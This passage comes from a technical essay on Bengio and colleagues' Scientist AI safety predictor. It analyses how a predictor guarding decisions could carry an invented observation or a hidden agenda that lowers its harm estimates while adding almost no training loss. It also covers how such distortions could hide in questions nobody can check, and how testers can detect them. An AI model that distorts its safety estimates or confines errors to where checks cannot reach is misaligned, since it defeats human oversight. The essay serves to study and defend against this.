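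An appendix replaces this rough figure with some geometry. Think of a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one axis for each question. Write d for the number of dimensions of a loss band, which is roughly the number of possible questions, and m_H for the "harm coordination dimension", the effective number of independent errors that H requires. If every direction is equally likely, then on average a fraction m_H / d of the arrow's squared length lies in the directions that matter for H. The probability that this fraction reaches some larger value v is at most

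exp{ −(d/2) × [ v log(v/r) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − r)) ] }, where r = m_H / d.

With a million dimensions and m_H = 10,000, the average fraction is 1%. The probability of reaching 5% is below 10^−8,900.

### Many errors with one cause

An invented observation produces this kind of coordinated pattern from a single error. Suppose the predictor guarding the chatbot answers as if a long study had found this style of conversation harmless, and this lowers its harm estimates enough to let all 10,000 turns through. If one in 100,000 predictors in some loss band has this error, R_shell is at least one in 100,000. The figure of 10^−20,000 then doesn't apply, because it is for predictors that make 10,000 separate errors.

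When errors all follow from one invented study, m_H is small because it counts only independent errors. Even 10,000 such errors count as roughly one. This removes nearly all of the rarity in the rough calculation, since 0.01 to the power 1 is only 0.01.

In the geometric calculation, however, a smaller m_H makes dangerous predictors rarer. With m_H = 1 and everything else unchanged, the probability of reaching 5% falls below 10^−106,000, because a random direction is less likely to align with one particular direction than with some combination of 10,000. The problem here is the assumption that every direction is equally likely, not the small m_H. When many harm estimates depend on one internal quantity, errors that move them all together should be far more common than errors in a random direction.

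Bengio and colleagues anticipate this in general terms, writing that the rarity could collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, where the loss hardly changes, and those directions contain a large share of the band. If harmful errors raise the loss substantially, they expect the geometric estimate to be conservative. The loss calculation above suggests that plausible inventions are nearly flat with respect to the data, because a clean trial can add at most 0.553 to the loss over the whole dataset. If so, R_shell is the weak term, and the bound can fail without a large C_bad.

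C_bad might also be large. Training may favour networks in which one estimate feeds many answers, because this is an efficient way to learn, and it may favour them more strongly than random sampling at the same loss would. Skewed records could have a similar effect. If researchers publish findings of no harm more often than findings of harm, a network that corrects for this imperfectly will tend to underestimate harm. But the objective does not reward an invented clean trial more than an invented report of poisoning. Without such a skew, an error in an internal estimate should be about as likely to raise the estimate of harm as to lower it. Dangerous errors should then be no more likely than cautious ones, but this is much weaker reassurance than a probability of one in 10^20,000.

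The danger of a single invention depends on how many decisions it affects. An imaginary clean trial of one compound affects decisions about that compound and perhaps a few related ones, so it is unlikely to bring about a large-scale H. An invention that lowers the estimated harm of everything an AI agent does would be far more dangerous, but it would normally conflict with more of the data. If the dataset records 200 actions by the agent and 20 of them caused damage, the claim that a thorough audit found the agent harmless fits those records badly. The worst case is probably a new agent with no records in the dataset, because an invented audit would then affect thousands of future decisions and hardly any past ones.

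Bengio and colleagues outline a way to test their claim that such predictors are rare. Researchers would draw many random initialisations, run many independent trainings, and record the losses. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands in which training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute a claimed small value of R_shell, but finding none would prove little, since the search might have looked in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds noise to each step so that the network moves among settings of similar loss. They also suggest checking whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimiser predict which networks in a band are dangerous, because training could then favour those networks by accident.

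An invented observation gives the search a definite target. Researchers could build a small artificial world in which they can compute the honest posterior, train networks on records from it, and count how many answer as if some reassuring event had happened. They could also plant the invented observation in a network and measure how much the loss rises. If the loss stayed in the same band, this would show that networks with the invention exist in that band, but estimating R_shell would still require knowing how common they are.

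### Hidden agendas and plain inventions

Bengio and colleagues consider one case in which a single cause produces many errors. The predictor might give too much weight to an explanation of the data that involves a hidden malicious agent. This is a kind of invented observation, because raising the odds of an explanation beyond what the data support is mathematically the same as conditioning on virtual evidence for it. They reply that the optimiser has no information about where such predictors lie, so it could favour them only by accident. This is a reasonable argument for a small C_bad, but it doesn't settle R_shell, because it doesn't establish how common the overweighted explanation was to begin with.

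They also argue that if the honest posterior itself favoured a malicious agent, people could discover this by asking the system to explain the data, and the system's estimates would become more cautious because a malicious agent makes harm more likely. An invented clean trial makes the estimates less cautious, so this second protection does not apply.

Asking for explanations might help. In the 2026 design, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor estimates their probabilities before combining them into an answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a chain of such statements cannot look plausible at each step and still reach a harmful conclusion without raising the loss. But if every step comes from P(. | E), the steps support the conclusion. "A replicated trial found no toxicity" is a good reason to answer 0.026. The mistake is in the premise, and an auditor would have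 to notice that nothing in the data supports it. That may be easy for an identifiable trial, but with virtual evidence the explanation may contain no false premise about a separate event, only a low estimate of toxicity itself.

Bengio and colleagues made an earlier argument, in 2025, that theories with hidden agendas suffer a double penalty. Their prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" make it 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. The agenda would also tend to make the theory's predictions less accurate, which lowers the probability the theory gives to the data. In a network with limited computation, any computation spent on a long-term plan is also unavailable for prediction. They add that the threat from hidden agendas needs more research.

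This is a good argument against a predictor that works out, question by question, which lie would serve its goal. A plain invented observation carries a much smaller penalty. Measured against the honest posterior, the penalty for inventing a clean trial is log2(1 / 0.575) = 0.8 bits, a factor of 1.74, whereas ten bits would be a factor of 1,024. The predictor also doesn't need to plan when it answers, because it only has to apply the rules of probability to one extra record. The double penalty therefore makes it less likely that a hidden goal selected the invention, but it penalises accidental inventions fairly lightly. Accidental inventions are less worrying on average, since nothing coordinates them with one another, but the predictor's answers alone would not show which kind it had.

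### Distortions confined to questions nobody can check

A predictor could avoid most of the added loss by distorting its answers only where no records exist. This is difficult where the rules of probability connect those answers to ones that records do cover.

Suppose that toxicity cannot be checked but that records show whether exposed workers have raised liver enzymes. As in the earlier example, a predictor that gives toxicity a probability of 0.026 can keep the honest 0.280 for raised enzymes if it increases their probability given a harmless compound from 0.10 to 0.269. Without that change, its answers would violate the law of total probability, and a coherence test would catch it. Increasing the 0.7 for toxic compounds instead would not be enough, because even an increase to 1 would bring the total to only 0.123.

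| Question | Honest posterior | Clean trial invented | Toxicity distorted, enzymes kept honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.300 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Raised enzymes | 0.280 | 0.116 | 0.280 |
| Raised enzymes, given harmless | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.269 |
| Toxic, given raised enzymes | 0.750 | 0.158 | 0.065 |

The last column is coherent, but it conflicts with other records. If the data cover a hundred other compounds known to be harmless, ten of which raised workers' enzymes, a predictor that gave each compound a 0.269 probability of raising them would have 8.8 more loss than one that gave 0.10. Inventing the clean trial could add at most a sixteenth of that. The predictor has kept one answer honest by distorting a general relation between toxicity and enzymes, and many records reflect such relations.

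Bengio and colleagues make this kind of sharing a formal requirement. Every future variable must have a counterpart in the past that obeys the same causal mechanism, so the mechanism that makes workers ill tomorrow must also account for recorded illness. A distortion of the mechanism would then show up in past data. The requirement protects less against an invented particular fact, because the predictor can get every mechanism right and still be wrong about whether somebody ran a clean trial of this compound.

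The predictor could also combine the two and treat this compound as an exception. It might keep 0.10 for harmless compounds in general but answer as if the workers at this factory had some other liver complaint. The contradiction then arises in questions about that complaint, such as whether the workers took sick leave or saw a doctor. If those questions have recorded answers, the predictor needs another exception. Each exception is a further invention and adds to the total disturbance, unless the earlier inventions make it certain. The process ends when the remaining effects reach only questions with no recorded answers.

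If the checkable questions are independent of E, inventing E changes none of their answers, so no contradiction arises. The checkable facts must be independent of E when taken together. For example, if E is "the two coins landed the same way up", each coin alone is independent of E, but the two results together settle whether E is true. A predictor that invented E would give honest answers about each coin alone, but a wrong answer about the second coin when given the first coin's result.

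Full independence is hard to satisfy in a subject with plenty of data. If E bears on other facts only through toxicity, everything checkable has to be independent of toxicity too. But suppose the question is whether the compound causes cancer thirty years after exposure, and no known measurement gives an earlier sign. The honest answer might be 0.30, because three in ten similar compounds turned out to be carcinogenic. The training data cannot contradict a predictor that answers 0.026 for this one compound, because that answer leaves the three-in-ten rate unchanged and no record shows whether this compound is carcinogenic.

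Training could in principle penalise the answer without any records, because the objective covers every question the predictor might receive, and Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions some minimum weight. But applying a penalty requires computing that the honest answer is 0.30. The 2025 design shows how this might happen. A "world model" generates theories that explain the data, and a separate network, the "inference machine", learns to answer questions, largely from simulated cases that the world model produces. These cases can cover matters that have no real records, and the world model can produce as many as the available computing power allows.

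Whether training corrects the invention depends on which part contains it. If it is only in the inference machine, the compound is carcinogenic in 30% of the simulated cases, but the inference machine gives a probability of 2.6%. This error adds 0.50 to its expected loss every time the question comes up, so training should correct it. If the invention is in the world model, the compound is carcinogenic in only 2.6% of the simulated cases, and training teaches the inference machine that distorted answer. An error in the inference machine could also spread to the world model, because Bengio and colleagues expect that, in practice, the inference machine may help to estimate how well each theory fits the data.

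A tester can check some questions that training could not, because the answers arrived after the designers fixed the dataset or were held out of it. But the invented observations that survive training are those that hardly change the predictor's answers about the recorded facts, so they will mostly have little effect on its answers about new records of the same kind. The first long-term study of exposed workers might reveal something about the thirty-year cancer risk, but more of the same enzyme measurements from other compounds would not.

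## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

Most held-out records won't help a tester detect an invented observation, so the tester has to choose probes deliberately, starting from the answer that looks wrong. Suppose the predictor gives a compound a 2.6% chance of being toxic. A toxicologist finds this surprisingly low because three in ten similar compounds turned out to be toxic, so the tester could start from this answer.

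1. List observations that would justify the answer. Going from 30% to 2.6% takes an observation 16 times as probable if the compound is harmless as if it is toxic. A clean replicated trial is that strong, and so might be a finding that the body does not absorb the compound.
2. Estimate how far each candidate would move the answers to other questions.
3. Keep the questions whose answers the tester knows or can obtain.
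4. Rank these by how much evidence they should give about the candidate.
5. Add a control question, whose answer the candidate should not move.

Which questions to ask depends on which observation the predictor may have invented. A predictor that has invented the finding about absorption will predict no trace of the compound in workers' blood. Its answer on whether an ethics committee approved a trial will change much less than if it had invented the trial.

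The second step is probably the hardest. The suspect predictor can supply P(B | E), because its answers to questions that assume E are still honest. The tester has to get P(B) and P(B | not E) from somewhere else, such as a reference predictor, base rates or experts. AI forecasters may not be much help yet. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions around the end of 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Rough estimates may still be good enough to rank probes, because probes differ so much in value.

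### Ranking the probes

The evidence a probe B should give about E is their mutual information:

I(B; E) = H(P(B)) − P(E) × H(P(B | E)) − P(not E) × H(P(B | not E)),

where H(x) = −x log2(x) − (1 − x) log2(1 − x). H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The formula takes the uncertainty about B and subtracts what would remain, on average, for somebody who knew whether E was true. It is symmetric, so it also gives the average amount that the answer to B reveals about E.

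The table applies it to the toxicity example, with the clean trial as the candidate.

| Question | Honest posterior | Answer from P(. \| E) | Information about E (bits) | Possible source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a replicated trial find no toxicity? (E) | 0.575 | 1 | 0.984 | Everyone who might have run one |
| Did a journal report such a trial? | 0.560 | 0.900 | 0.521 | Library search |
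| Is the compound toxic? | 0.300 | 0.026 | 0.392 | None yet |
| Did an ethics committee approve a trial? | 0.788 | 1 | 0.321 | The committee's minutes |
| Do exposed workers have raised enzymes? | 0.280 | 0.116 | 0.133 | Unpublished blood tests |
| Was there a hepatitis outbreak, given raised enzymes? | 0.232 | 0.483 | 0.072 | Hepatitis tests on the same workers |
| Did the regulator issue a warning? | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.036 | Later announcements |
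| Did the manufacturer change its supplier? | 0.348 | 0.332 | 0.001 | Later announcements |
| Was there a hepatitis outbreak? (control) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | Local health authority |

The top of the table shows the tester's main difficulty. The answers to the questions closest to E move most, but those questions can be as hard to settle as the target. To establish that no clean trial exists, the tester would have to rule out every unpublished trial. Anyone can find out whether the manufacturer changed its supplier, but the enzyme question is over a hundred times as useful. Records kept by committees and journals partly solve this problem, because they are closely connected to the trial and easy to check. They don't help if the invented observation would have left no records.

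Mutual information averages over both possible outcomes, so it can undervalue a probe with one decisive outcome. For example, the ethics committee probe ranks below the journal probe by this measure, but a clean trial needs the committee's approval. If the minutes show that the committee never gave approval (a 21% probability under the honest posterior), there was no clean trial.

The values in the table also can't be summed to get the value of several probes together. In the original chain, the enzymes screen off the warning and the supplier from E, so a tester who already has the blood tests learns nothing more about E from either. After choosing one probe, the tester should rank the others again by what they would add to it.

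The hepatitis question works as a control only if the context leaves out the raised enzymes. If the suspect's answers about outbreaks at many factories were also badly wrong, it would probably be bad at predicting workers' health in general. When the context mentions the raised enzymes, the same question becomes a probe that gives twice as much evidence as the question about the regulator's warning.

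*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to having a language model propose the probes. It gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market and asked for subquestions whose answers would change people's estimates. It scored each subquestion with an estimate of the same mutual information, based on how much the market price changed between the day before its answer came out and the day after. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing, and the weaker models did no better than it. Scores correlated closely with general ability, so newer models should do better, but for now it seems wise to have a toxicologist review the list.

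### Where the true answers come from

A held-out answer leaks if the predictor can get it, or a strong hint of it, from its training data or the context. In forecasting research, leaks make a model look more skilful than it is. Here they would hide the distortion, since a predictor with a record of the blood tests will answer the enzyme question correctly even if it has invented an observation.

Even a partial leak can remove most of a forecast's squared error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The squared error then shrinks to (1 − w)² of its original size, so a leak that moves the forecast halfway removes three quarters of it. A leak would likewise shrink the error that a tester hopes will reveal an invented observation.

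**Events after the data cut-off.** Outcomes that do not exist yet cannot leak. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, asks only about unresolved events, drawn from prediction platforms and regularly updated data series. The drawback is that testers must wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system waits 50 days for a place in the main ranking, although preliminary results usually come after about ten. A tester could do the same with the regulator's next decision. The method does not work for a cancer that takes thirty years to appear, or for a past fact that no future event will reveal.

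To save time, testers often use events that happened after the model's cut-off but before the day of the test. The answers can leak to the model in several ways, including through training data from after the stated cut-off. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that developers' stated cut-offs are only a guide. GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023, but when its instructions put the cut-off in November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using only events after the model's release.

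The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a tester in 2027 uses only questions that have already been settled. The tester can include "Will the regulator issue a warning by 2030?" only if the regulator has already issued one, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed any possible answer.

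Documents supplied with a question can also leak later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 settled forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had changed since publication, and others carried links to newer stories. One page, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025, leaked an answer by omission. It listed no war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

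Current practice is stricter. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the training cut-off of every model tested. The agents could search an archive of pages captured before that date, along with live pages that a reviewing model had cleared. The reviewing model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't favour pages that fitted the outcome. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that the first should have withheld. *OracleProto* (2026), which filters search results differently, still found later facts in 1.37% of a sample of 10,000. Such small rates matter when an agent reads dozens of pages for each question.

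A tester cannot hold out an answer by telling the model to forget it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had done much better on questions whose answers were probably in their training data than on questions about later events. The instruction removed only 48% of that difference. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites similar failures with economic data.

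A tester also can't find leaks simply by comparing scores on older and newer questions. Zhang and Stadie compared them for five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off. Four of the five still did better on the older half, because a model legitimately knows more about the period near its cut-off. The same pattern is the usual sign of a leak, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the two explanations, however many questions there are. The tester needs outside evidence, such as a sudden change in accuracy at a known cut-off or a comparable model that certainly hasn't seen the answers.

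**Unpublished measurements.** Some laboratories run prediction contests using results they haven't published. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* asks participants to predict how strongly compounds activate PXR, a receptor linked to liver damage and drug interactions, and scores the predictions against measurements it has withheld. This is close to what the toxicity example needs. The exact result can't leak while the laboratory keeps it private, but published results on very similar compounds may reveal most of it. The method works only for things that somebody has measured or could soon measure, and a receptor test is only an indirect measure of whether a compound makes people ill.

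**Computations and proofs.** A tester can write a new program, run it on random inputs and be confident that no record of the output exists. The predictor may be able to work out the answer by reasoning, but that isn't a leak. These questions serve mainly as controls, because mathematical truths do not depend on whether anybody tested the compound. A simulation of the compound has the same limitation, since it shows only what its own assumptions imply. Computation is more useful when the invented observation is itself computational. For example, if the predictor answers as though somebody had proved an AI agent's code free of a certain flaw, the tester can look for the flaw.

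**Withheld records.** The designers can remove records from the dataset before training and keep them for testing. This gives them the most control, since they can choose records close to the questions that matter. But they have to choose before anyone knows which answers will look suspicious, and the predictor loses the data. They can also easily miss copies and traces of what they remove. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Similarly, a review article left in the dataset might quote the blood tests the designers removed. Withheld records also can't test answers about anything that nobody recorded, and those that resemble the training data will mostly show small ripples, for the reasons given earlier.

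Scientist AI would make some of this easier because its dataset is fixed and gives a source and a time for reported claims. A tester could know exactly where the data stop and could withhold everything from one laboratory. Starting the predictor from an existing language model would bring in text that the dataset doesn't list. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to do this, but they do suggest experiments that would, and in those the tester could no longer be sure what the predictor had been trained on.

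### Searching for the invented observation itself

All of these probes work only if the tester has thought of the right candidate. A more direct approach uses the fact that the predictor treats E as certain. The tester collects many statements, asks for the probability of each without a context, and looks for any that get more than, say, 0.99 although nothing in the data supports them.

A statement can be supported by a record or by a deduction. Bengio and colleagues call a statement deducible from an event if the prior, conditioned on that event, gives the statement a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Overwhelming evidence can also make an honest predictor almost certain of statements that are not deducible. The search will therefore turn up many harmless statements, and somebody will have to judge the evidence for each one.

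A second test narrows the list by adding a candidate observation to the context and asking about toxicity again. Adding the clean trial lowers an honest predictor's answer, but a predictor that already treats the trial as real still answers 0.026. If adding an observation that should matter doesn't change the answer, the predictor is probably already answering as though it had happened. This test needs no held-out answers, but a predictor with a genuine record of the trial would behave the same way, so the tester still has to look for the record.

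That last step is close to hopeless with an ordinary language model, because a tester who finds no source can't tell whether the training data lacked one or the search missed it. Scientist AI's dataset is labelled, so the tester could look for a direct observation of the trial, and then for any claim that the trial took place. Both searches are necessary, because most ordinary knowledge rests on what people have said, and the lack of a direct observation is therefore not suspicious in itself.

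Explanation traces would help the tester decide which statements to look up. Scientist AI can return its Explainer's intermediate statements together with the answer. If "a replicated trial found no toxicity" appears among them with a probability near 1, the tester has found E without guessing. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a comparable method on forecasts. It splits the model's stated reasons into single claims and traces each one to a dated source, to catch knowledge from after the forecast date. The same check would catch a claim that has no source.

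Checking a predictor's reasons works only if they mention the claim. In Li and colleagues' experiment, more than 98% of the written reasoning under the cut-off instruction contained no later facts, but the forecasts still benefited from them. The models trained specifically to reason had the explanations most free of later facts, yet they kept the largest advantage on questions they had been told to treat as unknown. Scientist AI would be less prone to this problem because its answer depends on the probabilities of the intermediate statements, but Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal knowledge might never be expressed as a statement.

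Virtual evidence is that kind of knowledge. This search would find nothing, because there is no separate event that the predictor wrongly treats as certain. The probability it gives a clean trial, 0.780, would not stand out. Adding the trial to the context would lower its probability of toxicity further, from 0.026 to 0.002. The tester would correctly conclude that the predictor had not invented the trial, but would be no closer to knowing what was wrong.

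### A precedent in Bayesian networks

Builders of medical diagnosis systems faced a related problem decades ago. Their systems used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each variable. A user enters a patient's findings, and the program computes the probability of each disease. If one finding is wrong, the program usually still computes a diagnosis and gives no warning.

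Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, added a warning to HUGIN, a program for such networks. They reasoned that correct findings from one case should tend to support one another, and so should be more probable together than if they were independent. Their conflict measure for findings x, ..., y is

conf(x, ..., y) = log2 [ P(x) × ... × P(y) / P(x and ... and y) ].

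A positive value suggests a conflict. In their small example, Mr Holmes hears at his office that his burglar alarm has gone off. His seismometer, which would pick up an earthquake or a burglar's footsteps, shows no vibration. The conflict value here is 4.5, so the two findings occur together about 23 times less often than they would if they were independent.

They also tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. The network's builder gave them a full set of findings for a healthy patient, and the conflict came out at 23.3. They traced it to one part of the network, and the builder realised that he had given them 200 microvolts for a measurement that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

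A high conflict value can also come from a rare but genuine case, such as a flood setting off Mr Holmes's alarm. Jensen and colleagues count a conflict as explained away by a hypothesis H if log2 [P(H | findings) / P(H)] is larger than the conflict. For the flood this quantity is 5.6, which is larger than the conflict, so the flood explains it away. They left open how large a conflict has to be to be a cause for concern.

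In the toxicity example, a tester could enter the clean trial as a finding alongside the known facts. With honest probabilities, the conflict between the trial and raised enzymes is 1.3. Adding the regulator's warning brings the total down to almost zero, because the warning and the enzymes agree strongly enough to offset their conflict with the trial. HUGIN handles this by splitting the total into −1.3 for the warning and the enzymes, and 1.3 for the conflict between that pair and the trial.

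The tester has to get the honest probabilities from a reference predictor. The suspect gives E a probability of 1, so the conflict between E and any other finding is always zero when computed from the suspect's own answers. Established facts can still conflict with one another under the suspect's probabilities. Suppose the workers at one factory had raised enzymes and there was no hepatitis outbreak. The conflict between these facts is 0.2 for the honest predictor and 0.8 for the distorted one, which gives hepatitis more weight as an explanation for the enzymes. Both values are positive, so the tester would need to know roughly what an honest predictor gives before treating 0.8 as a sign of distortion.

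Later methods compare whole bodies of evidence. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) splits the evidence about one quantity into two independent groups, estimates the quantity from each, and measures how far the estimates disagree. A tester could similarly compare the suspect's answer on toxicity with an estimate based only on held-out health records. This comparison needs no guess about E, so it could reveal virtual evidence too, provided the health records give a reasonably precise estimate.

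## Telling an invented observation from ordinary error

Suppose the tester has asked the probes and learned the true answers. We call these outcomes, taken together, D. For instance, D might be "workers at the first factory had raised enzymes, and workers at the second did not". The suspect predictor did badly on the probes. It may have invented an observation, or made the kind of mistake that honest predictors also make.

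### How strongly the outcomes count

Start with the simplest comparison. Either the suspect's probabilities are right, as they might be if its data really contained a clean trial, or the suspect invented the trial and the outcomes follow the honest posterior. The likelihood ratio for invention is P(D) / P(D | E), and Bayes' rule rearranges it in the same way as it did the added training loss:

P(D) / P(D | E) = P(E) / P(E | D).

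The left side measures how much better the honest posterior predicted the outcomes, and the right side measures how far the outcomes lower the probability of E. The data therefore count against the distorted predictor exactly as much as they lower the probability of the invented observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this symmetry the "Probability Ratio Rule": E changes the probability of D by the same factor as D changes the probability of E.

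This saves work because the tester can estimate how probable it now looks that the trial exists. If the ethics committee's minutes rule it out, P(E | D) is zero and the ratio is infinite. If the trial turns out to exist, the ratio is 0.575, which favours the suspect by a factor of 1.74, the largest factor in the suspect's favour that any outcomes can give.

If the compound proves toxic, the ratio is 0.575 / 0.05 = 11.5, and further health data cannot raise it. When the outcomes depend on E only through toxicity, P(E | D) is a weighted average of 0.05 (the probability of a clean trial if the compound is toxic) and 0.80 (the probability if it is harmless), so it never falls below 0.05. Even if a thousand blood tests left no doubt that the compound was toxic, P(E | D) would still be 0.05.

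The ratio can exceed this ceiling only with outcomes that bear on the trial in some other way. If the compound is toxic and a library search also finds no journal report of a clean trial, P(E | D) falls to 0.0058 and the ratio rises to 99. For virtual evidence as strong as the trial, the ceiling is also 11.5, but it applies to every possible probe, because virtual evidence produces no reports or minutes to look for.

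The tester won't usually be lucky enough to get the most damaging outcome. The average of the log of the ratio, when the outcomes follow the honest posterior, is again a relative entropy, now with the honest distribution first. For toxicity it is

0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.026) + 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.974) = 0.50.

The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. No set of probes that depend on E only through toxicity can have a higher average. The table gives the average for single probes and roughly how many separate compounds the tester would have to check to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 if the suspect had invented a clean trial for each.

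| Probe | Expected evidence (nats) | Compounds needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.50 | 6 |
| Raised enzymes | 0.10 | 30 |
| Regulator's warning | 0.023 | 130 |
| Change of supplier | 0.0006 | 5,000 |

The last row shows the 1.6-point shift, which nobody would notice in a single answer. Probably no tester has five thousand compounds with known supply histories.

Multiplying the ratios from several questions about one compound does not generally give the correct combined ratio, because the answers all depend on whether the compound is toxic. Suppose several factories use the compound, and their enzyme results are independent of one another once we know whether it is toxic. Each raised result, taken alone, has a ratio of 0.280 / 0.116 = 2.42.

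| Factories checked, all with raised enzymes | Separate ratios multiplied | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 34 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 6,900 | 11.5 |

Multiplying slightly understates the evidence from two factories, but it overstates the evidence from three or more, by a factor of 600 at ten. This happens because the first few results nearly prove that the compound is toxic. Both predictors then assign a high probability to raised enzymes at the next factory, so a raised result no longer distinguishes them. Adding the averages overstates the evidence for the same reason. Six factories at 0.10 nats each would total 0.60 nats, which is more than learning directly whether the compound is toxic could provide.

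The tester gets the correct ratio by adding each outcome to the context before asking the next question. The product of the ratios is then P(D) / P(D | E) by the definition of conditional probability. In the original chain, the warning therefore has a ratio of 1 once the context includes the enzymes.

Evidence multiplies across unrelated cases. If the suspect invented a clean trial for each of two compounds, and both prove toxic, the ratio is 11.5 × 11.5, or about 132. This assumes that the toxicity and trial of one compound are independent of those of the other. If the suspect instead invented a single review that cleared both, the tester has to use the identity to work out how improbable that review has become.

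### Scores, calibration and when to stop

People who evaluate forecasters use scoring rules, which assign each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and rarely compute likelihood ratios by hand. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real probabilities. Two common examples are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

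The log score suits this test because the difference between two predictors' total log scores is the log of the likelihood ratio. If the compound is toxic, the suspect's penalty is 3.65 and the honest predictor's is 1.20, and the difference of 2.44 is the log of a likelihood ratio of 11.5. The Brier penalty for an answer never exceeds 1, even when something the suspect called impossible happens, and such outcomes are the strongest evidence of an invented observation. However, under the log score, one wrong entry in the tester's own records can produce an enormous penalty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, keep probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the log penalty to 6.9. A tester could do the same, though the evidence would be slightly weaker.

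A score mixes several qualities of a forecast, and Wang and colleagues note that a good Brier score does not show that the probabilities can be taken at face value. They therefore measure calibration separately. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency across bins of similar forecasts, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

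Checking calibration has a large advantage here because the tester needs neither a candidate for E nor the honest posterior. If the suspect invented clean trials for a hundred compounds, gave each a 2.6% chance of being toxic, and thirty were toxic, its answers are badly calibrated. But the method pools all answers that give the same probability. Suppose the suspect gives 2.6% to a thousand compounds, and only ten of those answers rest on inventions. About 29 compounds will be toxic instead of 26, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Grouping the answers by subject, or by the decision they affect, would work better than grouping them by probability.

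The tester also has to decide when to stop. Outcomes arrive over months, and anyone watching them will be inclined to announce a result when they look bad. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that this invalidates ordinary significance tests, because someone who keeps checking will typically find a "significant" result eventually, even when there is nothing to find. A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. By Ville's inequality, if the outcomes follow the suspect's probabilities, the ratio has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. A tester who raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20 therefore accuses such a suspect at most 5% of the time, however often the tester checks.

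Early stopping can also save a lot of data. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, each with error rates of about 5%. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needs about 138 on average.

On a single compound, Wald's test would never end. With probes that depend on E only through toxicity, the ratio always stays between 0.72 and 11.5, so it reaches neither limit. (A tester who decides beforehand to check toxicity and nothing else can do better. The suspect itself gives toxicity a probability of 2.6%, so an alarm whenever the compound is toxic would wrongly accuse a suspect with correct probabilities only 2.6% of the time. That tester gives up the freedom to keep looking.)

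Ville's inequality also requires the tester to combine the ratios properly. Ramdas and Wang show that the tester can safely multiply the ratios when they are independent, or when each one takes the earlier outcomes into account. When the dependence between them is unknown, the tester can only average them. If the tester asks separately about ten factories with raised enzymes, the combined ratio is then only 2.4, so leaving out the context greatly weakens the evidence.

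*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) builds calibration tests on the same principle. Its example is a weather forecaster who plans to check a year of forecasts and notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test is no longer valid if she stops there, but if she waits and the bias reverses, the full year may look fine. The paper's tests stay valid if she stops early, so she can act on the bias at six months.

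### Honest predictors that err together

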